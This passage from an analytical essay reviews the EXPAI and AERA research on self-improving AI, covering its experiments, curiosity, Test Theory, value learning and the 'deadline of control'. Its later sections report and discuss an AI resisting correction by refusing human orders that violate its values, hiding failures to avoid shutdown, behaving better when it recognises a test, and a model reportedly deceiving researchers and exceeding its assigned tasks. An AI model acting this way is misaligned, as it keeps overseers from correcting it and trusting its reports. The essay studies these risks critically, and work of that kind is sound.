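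The second experiment was an interview about recycling. The objects included a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper, and the speakers used 100 words in free-form sentences. The designers gave the system no grammar. It observed for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, and Nivel and colleagues again found no errors afterwards. A statistical search for recurring sequences of speech and movement found similar question-and-answer timing in all conditions, but the two people together produced somewhat more complex patterns than the system.

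The most impressive result came when the designers added a time limit to the interview. AERA had seen an interviewer interrupt near the end. When AERA took over as interviewer, the interviewee deliberately gave overlong answers to the first questions, which AERA had never seen happen. It predicted that the interview would run over time, so it interrupted. It could not have done this by copying a recorded sequence, so the result is good evidence that AERA could use learned models to pursue a goal in a new situation.

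The evidence for "no errors" is narrow. In the first experiment, the system observed two of its developers. In the second, it was tested with someone it had already observed. Nivel and colleagues expected its skills to carry over to other people because the participants were not actors and had no script, but they did not test this with strangers. The recordings in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes in each role. At the pace of the observed conversations, half an hour is about 200 turns, and a system that made an error in 1.5% of turns would still complete 200 turns without an error about 5% of the time.

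The experiments also didn't test recursive self-improvement. Nivel and colleagues report how long the system observed and how well it performed afterwards, but not whether learning one thing made it faster at learning the next. A direct test would teach the recycling interview to two copies of the system, only one of which had already learned the block task, and compare how long they took. The demonstrator did not use AERA's built-in ability to model and control its own reasoning. It also had no curiosity, so it could not run experiments to find hidden causes. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that a general claim of bounded self-improvement requires evidence that the method scales up, and that it was too early to have any.

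The experiments were a limited test of safety because an interview about recycling offers few chances to do harm. The system had to respect a time limit, but doing so also served the interviewer's goals. It never had to choose between completing its task and respecting a constraint, so the experiments don't show how AERA's rule for resolving such conflicts would work in practice.

### Why scarce resources call for curiosity

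Steunebrink's prize-winning paper *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) addresses the missing curiosity. It starts from the fact that every real machine has limited energy, time and input. A machine is efficient if it reduces the energy it uses and effective if it reduces the time. It learns by compressing its input, finding regularities that let it store the same observations in fewer bits, and curiosity is the drive to do this.

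They adopt Schmidhuber's measure of how interesting an observation is:

interest ∝ −d(bits needed to describe the input) / dt

An observation is interesting to a curious machine while the machine is getting better at compressing it, so the machine looks for things it can still learn. Static on a screen stays boring because it has no pattern to find, and a familiar pattern is boring because the machine has already found it.

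The argument for curiosity is that knowledge gained now can save energy and time later. This requires future tasks to have something in common with what the machine explores, in addition to EXPAI's assumptions that the world is regular and not too hostile. Exploration also uses the resources the machine is supposed to save, so a robot that will do one familiar job for another week has little reason to explore. The paper's title is therefore too strong if it means that scarcity alone makes machines curious. AERA had scarce resources but no curiosity. The paper makes a better case that designers should build curiosity into machines that will do varied tasks over a long time.

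Steunebrink and colleagues divide the machine's activities into Work, Play and Dream. During Work, it uses what it already knows to achieve people's goals, and stores surprises for later. During Play, it explores, with a person nearby who can stop it or suggest something more useful. During Dream, it is cut off from the outside world, typically because nobody is available to supervise it. It processes the stored surprises, compresses its knowledge and invents goals for the next period of Play. The machine schedules these activities as processes, and with enough resources it could run them in parallel.

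This is a sensible safety arrangement because it confines the riskiest learning to times when someone is watching. But it is hard to reconcile with one of AERA's main purposes, which is to control machinery for long periods without its designers' help. Operators can't disconnect a power grid's controller every time its supervisor is away, so it would need constant human supervision or some other way to limit what it does alone.

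Dream also gives AERA time to compile its knowledge. Steunebrink and colleagues compare this to learning to tie shoelaces. A beginner who takes ten seconds may already know every step and just need practice to do it in three. Similarly, AERA can translate a chain of models that has proved useful and reliable into C++ code, compile it, and link the result back into the running program. The compiled version does the same thing faster and with less working memory. AERA moves the original models to disk in case the compiled version goes wrong and needs revision.

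This gives curiosity a practical purpose. AERA can look for models whose confidence is changing rapidly, test them by experiment, then delete the ones that fail and compile the ones that hold up. However, compilation makes the system harder for people to check, because the knowledge AERA relies on most becomes a black box. The original models on disk would help, provided people can be sure the compiled code still matches them. Compiling a chain of models also makes it faster but not more reliable. If ten models each work 99% of the time, a chain of them works about 90% of the time.

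### AERA since 2013

Thórisson wrote *Anytime Bounded Rationality* (2015) with Nivel, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber. The paper, listed on his publication page, *Kristinn R Thorisson*, develops AERA's method of planning with limited time. The system maintains several courses of action at once, over short and long periods, and keeps revising them as it learns, so that it has an action ready whenever it must act. This matters for a physical machine because its surroundings keep changing while it works out the best plan.

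Later work concentrated on theory and explanation. In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, Thórisson (2020) argued that a system built along these lines could learn about any phenomenon if its seed refers to things it can observe and the new phenomenon overlaps with something it already knows. The choice of seed is therefore important, even though the seed is small. AERA is suited to explanation because each of its models is a separate statement about what leads to what. In a master's thesis, Rörbeck (2022) assessed whether AERA and NARS, a reasoning system designed by Pei Wang, could explain what they had learned. Thórisson, Rörbeck and colleagues (2023) continued this work in *Explicit Goal-Driven Autonomous Self-Explanation Generation*. Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024) connected explanation with planning in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*,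 which won a best paper award from the AGI Society.

The record of demonstrations is much thinner. OpenAERA's *Publications* list, which runs to 2023, has five papers under "Evaluation & Demonstration". Two are 2014 reports on how the system learned to communicate, and the other three are about ways of testing AI systems. The recycling interview still seems to be the most complex task that AERA has been publicly shown to learn.

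Outside the project, researchers have taken more interest in its ideas than in the program. One example is *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a proposal for a different AGI design.

That design has a similar loop of predicting, measuring the error and rewriting small rules, but it leaves out several of AERA's specific commitments on how to represent rules, learn and direct attention. Steunebrink's later system, Holon, also repairs its knowledge when a prediction fails. In 2022, Steunebrink and colleagues wrote that it should be able to switch immediately, on request, from assembling one product to assembling another, with mostly the same equipment and a new list of defects to avoid. They argued that a trained neural network could not adapt in this way because its weights no longer change. Agents built on language models can now take new instructions in the middle of a task without retraining, which weakens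 that contrast.

In 2026, OpenAERA still described AERA, now called the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture, as under development. It also called AERA the only implemented system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement. Given the Darwin Gödel Machine, that claim is hard to accept unless "bounded recursive self-improvement" is defined very narrowly.

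## Teaching, testing and giving values to a growing machine

A system that changes itself in response to experience is only as safe as the experience it gets, so Steunebrink gave its teachers and examiners a large role. He told Muehlhauser in 2013 that researchers might need a "parental and social approach", in which they spend a lot of time with their creations, give them occasional school-like tests, and correct them. By 2016, according to Kumar, he wanted to ask how to grow an agent "from baby beginnings" so that it gains robust understanding and proper values. He said in his 2017 talk that people usually ask the wrong question, which is how to control an AI that is already very intelligent and can modify itself.

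The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, funded this work. Its grant record, *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, lists the amount as $196,650 and the intended result as "a widely applicable EXPAI growth control methodology". In an interview with Davey (2016) for *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, Steunebrink described this methodology as a pedagogy. It would determine what to teach an agent and in what order, how to test what the agent has understood, and whether to continue, reteach or return to the design stage.

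Kumar lists four publications from the project. One is the 2013 report on AERA, which predates the grant. The others are conference papers from 2016: *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, a paper on understanding and a paper on tasks. They supply pieces of the promised method, but none contains a curriculum or describes anyone using the method to raise a system. Kumar also mentions a set of requirements, "so far unpublished", for getting an EXPAI system to learn ethical values. No full version seems to have appeared since, though a set of Steunebrink's slides outlines the main ideas.

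### What counts as understanding

Steunebrink held that a system can respect a constraint only if it understands how its actions might lead to a violation, so examiners need a way to measure understanding. In *About Understanding*, Thórisson, Kremelberg, Steunebrink and colleagues (2016) say that an agent understands a thing to the extent that its models completely and accurately describe the thing's parts and how they relate to each other and to the rest of the world. A warehouse robot might know exactly how a forklift's wheels and mast work together, but not that forklift drivers reverse without looking when they are in a hurry.

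They propose four tests, which Steunebrink's slides rank from weakest to strongest:

- Predicting the thing. Correlations are enough for this, as with the yellow sign and the wet floor.
- Achieving goals that involve it. This requires knowledge of causes, though an agent can sometimes reach a goal by a trick it doesn't understand.
- Explaining it, which should expose such tricks.
- Re-creating it, by producing a model detailed enough to reproduce its essential features.

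A proper assessment needs all four. *About Understanding* concludes that AERA clearly passed the first two in its interviews and only partly demonstrated the others. It also reports four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances, whereas the 2013 report gave "no errors".

Explanation may be the hardest to test. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, including Steunebrink, point out in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that most systems are not built to explain themselves, so a system might model causes well but be unable to explain them. The opposite problem is at least as serious today, because language models can produce fluent explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers.

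### Test Theory

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* proposes a method called Test Theory for deciding how far to trust a growing system. A test has five parts, which a warehouse can illustrate:

- Requirements: the robot must bring a crate to the loading bay within three minutes without touching anyone.
- An agent: the robot.
- Pressure: the only route that is fast enough passes through a narrow aisle where people are working.
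- A stakeholder: the safety manager, who judges the result.
- Consequences: what the manager then decides to do with the robot.

Pressure brings the system close to violating both the task's constraints, here the deadline, and its long-term constraints, such as not harming people. The manager can then see which it gives up. Steunebrink and his co-authors want such tests to begin where failure would do little harm, so the manager might start with dummies in the aisle.

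The manager could put the robot to work, send it back for more lessons, scrap it, or conclude that the requirements were wrong and rewrite them. The last option is a strength of the scheme, because people often find out what they meant by a rule only when they see someone follow it badly.

In Test Theory, an agent that understands a thing well knows how to make it, destroy it, and use it in both common and new ways. The paper's example is a picture of a table lying upside down. An agent shows very little understanding if it answers only yes or no to "is this a table?" It shows much more if it says the object could be a table once somebody turned it over, because people use tables to keep things off the ground. It shows more still if it climbs on a table to reach something high up. Language models can now give the second answer easily, so that answer is weaker evidence of understanding than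 it seemed in 2016. The climbing test remains better evidence because the agent has to use its knowledge.

Test Theory also examines how a system fails. Suppose the manager gradually dims the warehouse lights. A robot that degrades gracefully drives more and more slowly, so people can see the problem before it fails. A brittle robot drives at full speed until it hits a shelf. A robust robot copes with much dimmer light, but it may also fail suddenly, with no warning from how it drives. Steunebrink and his co-authors argue that a robot with good understanding would notice the fading light and report that it was losing confidence before it failed.

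Examiners can check such reports by comparing them with results. If a robot reports 90% confidence in each of 200 deliveries, about 180 should succeed. This works for ordinary deliveries, but examiners will have few results for the rare and dangerous cases where they most need a warning. Bieger and colleagues add that when performance suddenly drops to zero, someone has to find out whether the system broke down or sensibly decided to stop.

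### Knowing what a test demands

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, another paper Steunebrink co-wrote, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) complain that AI researchers have no theory of tasks. Aircraft engineers, by comparison, can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means for the aircraft. Thórisson and colleagues suggest describing a task by its variables, the laws that change them, a starting state, and the states to reach or avoid, always with limits on time and energy. Researchers could then compare systems that had taken different tests, or make a test harder in a controlled way.

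One measure they propose is the share of possible action sequences that succeed, which is the chance that an agent acting at random would pass. If that chance is 1 in 10 for one task and 1 in 20 for another, the chance of passing both in sequence is 1 in 200.

They illustrate the approach with a car on a frictionless surface. It has a mass of 2, starts at rest at position 2, and must get past position 10 in under five seconds with some of its 10 units of energy left. At constant power P, the car has gained energy Pt after t seconds. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × v², so its speed v is √(Pt), and it has travelled ⅔√P × t^(3/2). Setting this equal to 8 gives:

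t = (12/√P)^(2/3)

The paper's low-energy solution, P = 0.15, takes 9.9 seconds by this formula, almost twice the time allowed. Its fastest solution runs at the maximum power of 10 and arrives in 2.9 seconds, but it uses up all the energy in the first second and coasts the rest of the way, so it fails the energy requirement. A constant power must be above about 1.15 to meet the deadline and below about 2.63 to leave any energy.

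The slip doesn't undermine the theory, and it is easy to find only because the task is described so precisely. But specialists misjudged a task with six variables and three requirements, and a stakeholder testing whether a robot treats people properly will have nothing nearly as clear to check against. The paper states that a full task theory does not exist yet.

### How a constraint becomes a value

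Steunebrink outlines the value-learning method in his slides *About Understanding and Values*, apparently from a 2016 colloquium at MIRI. He also titled the talk "Bas's Super Pessimistic Value Learning Method", because the method assumes that designers will fail to find the perfect utility function and cannot supply a full set of axioms. In his scheme, people impose constraints on the agent. A constraint becomes a value once the agent has a settled understanding of it and will protect it against interference from people, its surroundings or the agent itself.

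He expects this to happen as follows:

1. A logically inconsistent plan cannot be effective.
2. The system keeps the knowledge that proves effective, so its knowledge becomes more consistent over time.
3. Its understanding of each constraint becomes connected to much of its other knowledge, so corrupting that understanding would create contradictions.
4. During an early "sensitivity period" the system readily accepts new constraints. It becomes less open to them as it matures.
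5. As its knowledge about a constraint settles, the constraint turns into a value.

The third step explains how a robot might keep its understanding of what hurts people, but not why it would go on caring. A robot could know exactly which routes endanger the staff, and its predictions would be just as accurate if it dropped the constraint against hurting them. Steunebrink acknowledges that understanding is not enough. He adds that the system cannot delete constraints or modify its controller, and that it needs "meta-values", which commit it to keeping its values. So the commitment comes mostly from parts that the designers fixed at the start.

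Consistency would also preserve a mistake. If a robot learned early on that people are upright and moving, it might treat a worker lying on the floor as an obstacle to push aside. The more it had built on this idea, the harder the idea would be to correct.

### The deadline of control

Steunebrink argued in January 2017, at a workshop of the Beneficial AI conference, that values have to settle by a certain time. The argument runs:

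1. To control a powerful entity, the controller must be at least as powerful.
2. Some AIs could become much more powerful than humans and their tools.
3. The only way to control such an AI is therefore for it to control itself.
4. Its ethical values must therefore become stable constraints, since otherwise nobody has any assurance about its behaviour in the long run.
5. This must happen before the AI can stop someone from pressing the off-switch, either physically or by persuasion. He called this point the "deadline of control".

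The first premise is false as a general rule. A driver can stop a train thousands of times stronger than the driver, and a cheap circuit breaker can shut down a factory. The premise becomes true if "powerful" means "able to get one's way against the other", but then it is almost true by definition. A better version depends on how much control people want. *About Understanding* cites a theorem of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby to argue that a system's models must be as detailed as the relevant details of the thing they represent. Directing every decision of a superior AI would require a comparably detailed understanding of it, but being able to stop it requires only a working switch and a person willing to use it. Steunebrink was right to mention persuasion, because an AI could persuade that person not to use the switch even if the engineers had built it correctly.

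The third step also leaves out the option of not letting the AI get that far. Test Theory allows a stakeholder to halt a system's growth at any stage, and the talk lists limited resources among the bounds on a safe AI. The argument does support the conclusion that if people let a system outgrow every outside check, they will then depend on its values.

Nobody knows when the deadline will fall, and the slides give no way to estimate it. It could come much earlier if the system can persuade people, because a system that works with people talks to them long before it could physically overpower anyone. Examiners also have to keep pace with the system's growth. If its abilities doubled every three months and they tested it every six, it would be four times as capable at each test as at the previous one.

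### Teachers and programmers

In the same talk, Steunebrink criticised draft AI principles under discussion at the conference. One draft made designers and builders responsible for the moral implications of advanced AI. He objected that it ignored lifelong learning, and argued that teachers bear the greater responsibility, along with the institutions that accredit and monitor them. In his colloquium slides, he suggests that there should probably be laws on who may teach "baby AGIs".

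Another draft said that an AI that modifies its own algorithms must keep the whole new system verifiably safe. He called this "wrong and unsafe". A revised version asked for strict safety and control measures. He thought it still missed the crux, which was to get the AI to understand how chains of actions and events lead to ethical violations. A third draft would have barred any system with a conceivable chance of causing a global catastrophe unless disinterested experts judged the risk worth taking. He said this treated the AI as a black box and looked at the result, when people should pay attention to the process of teaching and testing it.

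His point about process is good, because an expert panel that first sees a system when it is finished has missed the stages when it was easiest to correct. But he puts too much responsibility on teachers. They inherit a learning procedure, a controller and a way of handling constraints that programmers have fixed, and teaching cannot correct a flaw in any of these. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* warns that, unlike schoolteachers, the people who grow an AI cannot assume a working brain that is ready to learn and adopt values. They are building the brain at the same time. While that is true, the programmers are at least as responsible as the teachers.

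### Who may change a value

EXPAI lets people revise a system's requirements while it runs, but the plan also needs values that resist change. According to the colloquium slides, a mature agent should hold out even against humans who deliberately or accidentally give it tasks that violate its values.

Suppose the owners find after five years that a rule against entering occupied aisles stops the robot from bringing a defibrillator to a collapsed worker, so they tell it to make an exception. A thief who wanted to use the robot against a guard might give it much the same instruction. Steunebrink doesn't say how the robot should distinguish a correction from an attack, or who decides which requirements are still open to revision. A password could show that the instruction came from the owners, but the owners themselves could ask for something terrible.

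Perhaps the most natural reading is that people revise everything freely until the deadline of control, after which the values are fixed. This removes the contradiction, but it brings back Steunebrink's worry about the Gödel machine, that a system might perfect itself in pursuit of a flawed goal. Unlike an initial utility function, the values would have been tested for years, but any flaw the tests missed would still become permanent. The alternative is to make openness to correction one of the fixed values. The system would then have to keep judging which people were entitled to correct it.

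### Tests that the system recognises

This plan depends on the tests, and the 2016 paper mentions in passing that stakeholders must test a system regularly before it becomes too powerful "(or capable of deception)". The description of a workshop included in Kumar's account of the project explains that a system that can reason about means and ends may have an incentive to hide failures that would get it shut down. Test Theory creates that incentive for a system required to stay alive, because the consequences of a test include the "trash bin". Staying alive is one of the paper's examples of a long-term requirement.

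Bieger and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem. A child left in a room with a multiple-choice test might fill it in properly, tick boxes to make a pretty pattern, or ignore it. The result measures the child's ability only if the child is trying to do what the examiner wants.

In 2025 and 2026, safety researchers found that advanced language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Some models mention the test in their written reasoning, and some behave better when they believe they are being tested. A good result may then show only that the model behaves well when it thinks it is being observed.

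Tests can still catch such a system if it sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in the rest because it mistakes them for real use. Its chance of passing 30 independent tests is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it recognises 99%, the chance is about 74%. Adding more tests of a kind the system already recognises achieves very little, so examiners should focus on making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

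Bieger and colleagues distinguish tests that observe only behaviour from tests that examine a system's internals, and EXPAI has an advantage in the second kind. To deceive its examiners, an EXPAI system would need granules that predict what examiners do and how they react. People could search for these granules, although a system that has compiled such knowledge into machine code would be harder to read.

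Test results can affect whether a model is released. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

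This case has most of the parts of Steunebrink's scheme, including a consequence that hurt the stakeholder. It also shows that tests can catch a model that is capable of deception, so the paper's deadline is not absolute. But it doesn't show how many deceptive models pass. The stakeholder was also the developer, which had launched several other models that month and had commercial reasons to launch this one. None of Steunebrink's five parts requires the person who judges a test to be independent of the person who profits from a pass. His proposal to regulate teachers and check their test results would help.

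### Obedience and static guarantees

By 2022 Steunebrink was describing safety quite differently. NNAISENSE (2022) lists his 24 March talk, "General-Purpose AI (AGI) applications in industry", in the programme of an online summit. Its abstract is probably the one that promises safe operation through "interactive goal alignment, verifiability, and obedience". Steunebrink meant the static guarantees about the system's limits to be used by the system in its own decisions as well as by human auditors.

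Some of the earlier plan survives. Customers would introduce the system in phases, having it first model an industrial process, then make recommendations, control the process, optimise it, and finally take on new tasks. Each phase builds on the one before, much as a system in Test Theory qualifies for its next stage. But formal assurance is now much more prominent. In 2017 he rejected a principle that demanded verifiable safety from self-modifying systems, yet in 2022 verifiability was one of his selling points. The two positions are compatible if he meant to verify only certain limits on what the system could do, which is a much smaller job than verifying everything it might become.

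The bigger change concerns obedience. The mature agent in the 2016 slides would refuse a human order that violated its values, whereas Holon accepts new goals and constraints at any time. Steunebrink and colleagues explicitly treat AI as a tool, not an organism. This is sensible for a factory, because the owner can change a bad instruction and is already legally responsible for the machinery. It also settles who may change a value by leaving that decision to whoever runs the system. Other people then have no protection against an owner who wants the system to do harm, unless the audited limits happen to rule that harm out.
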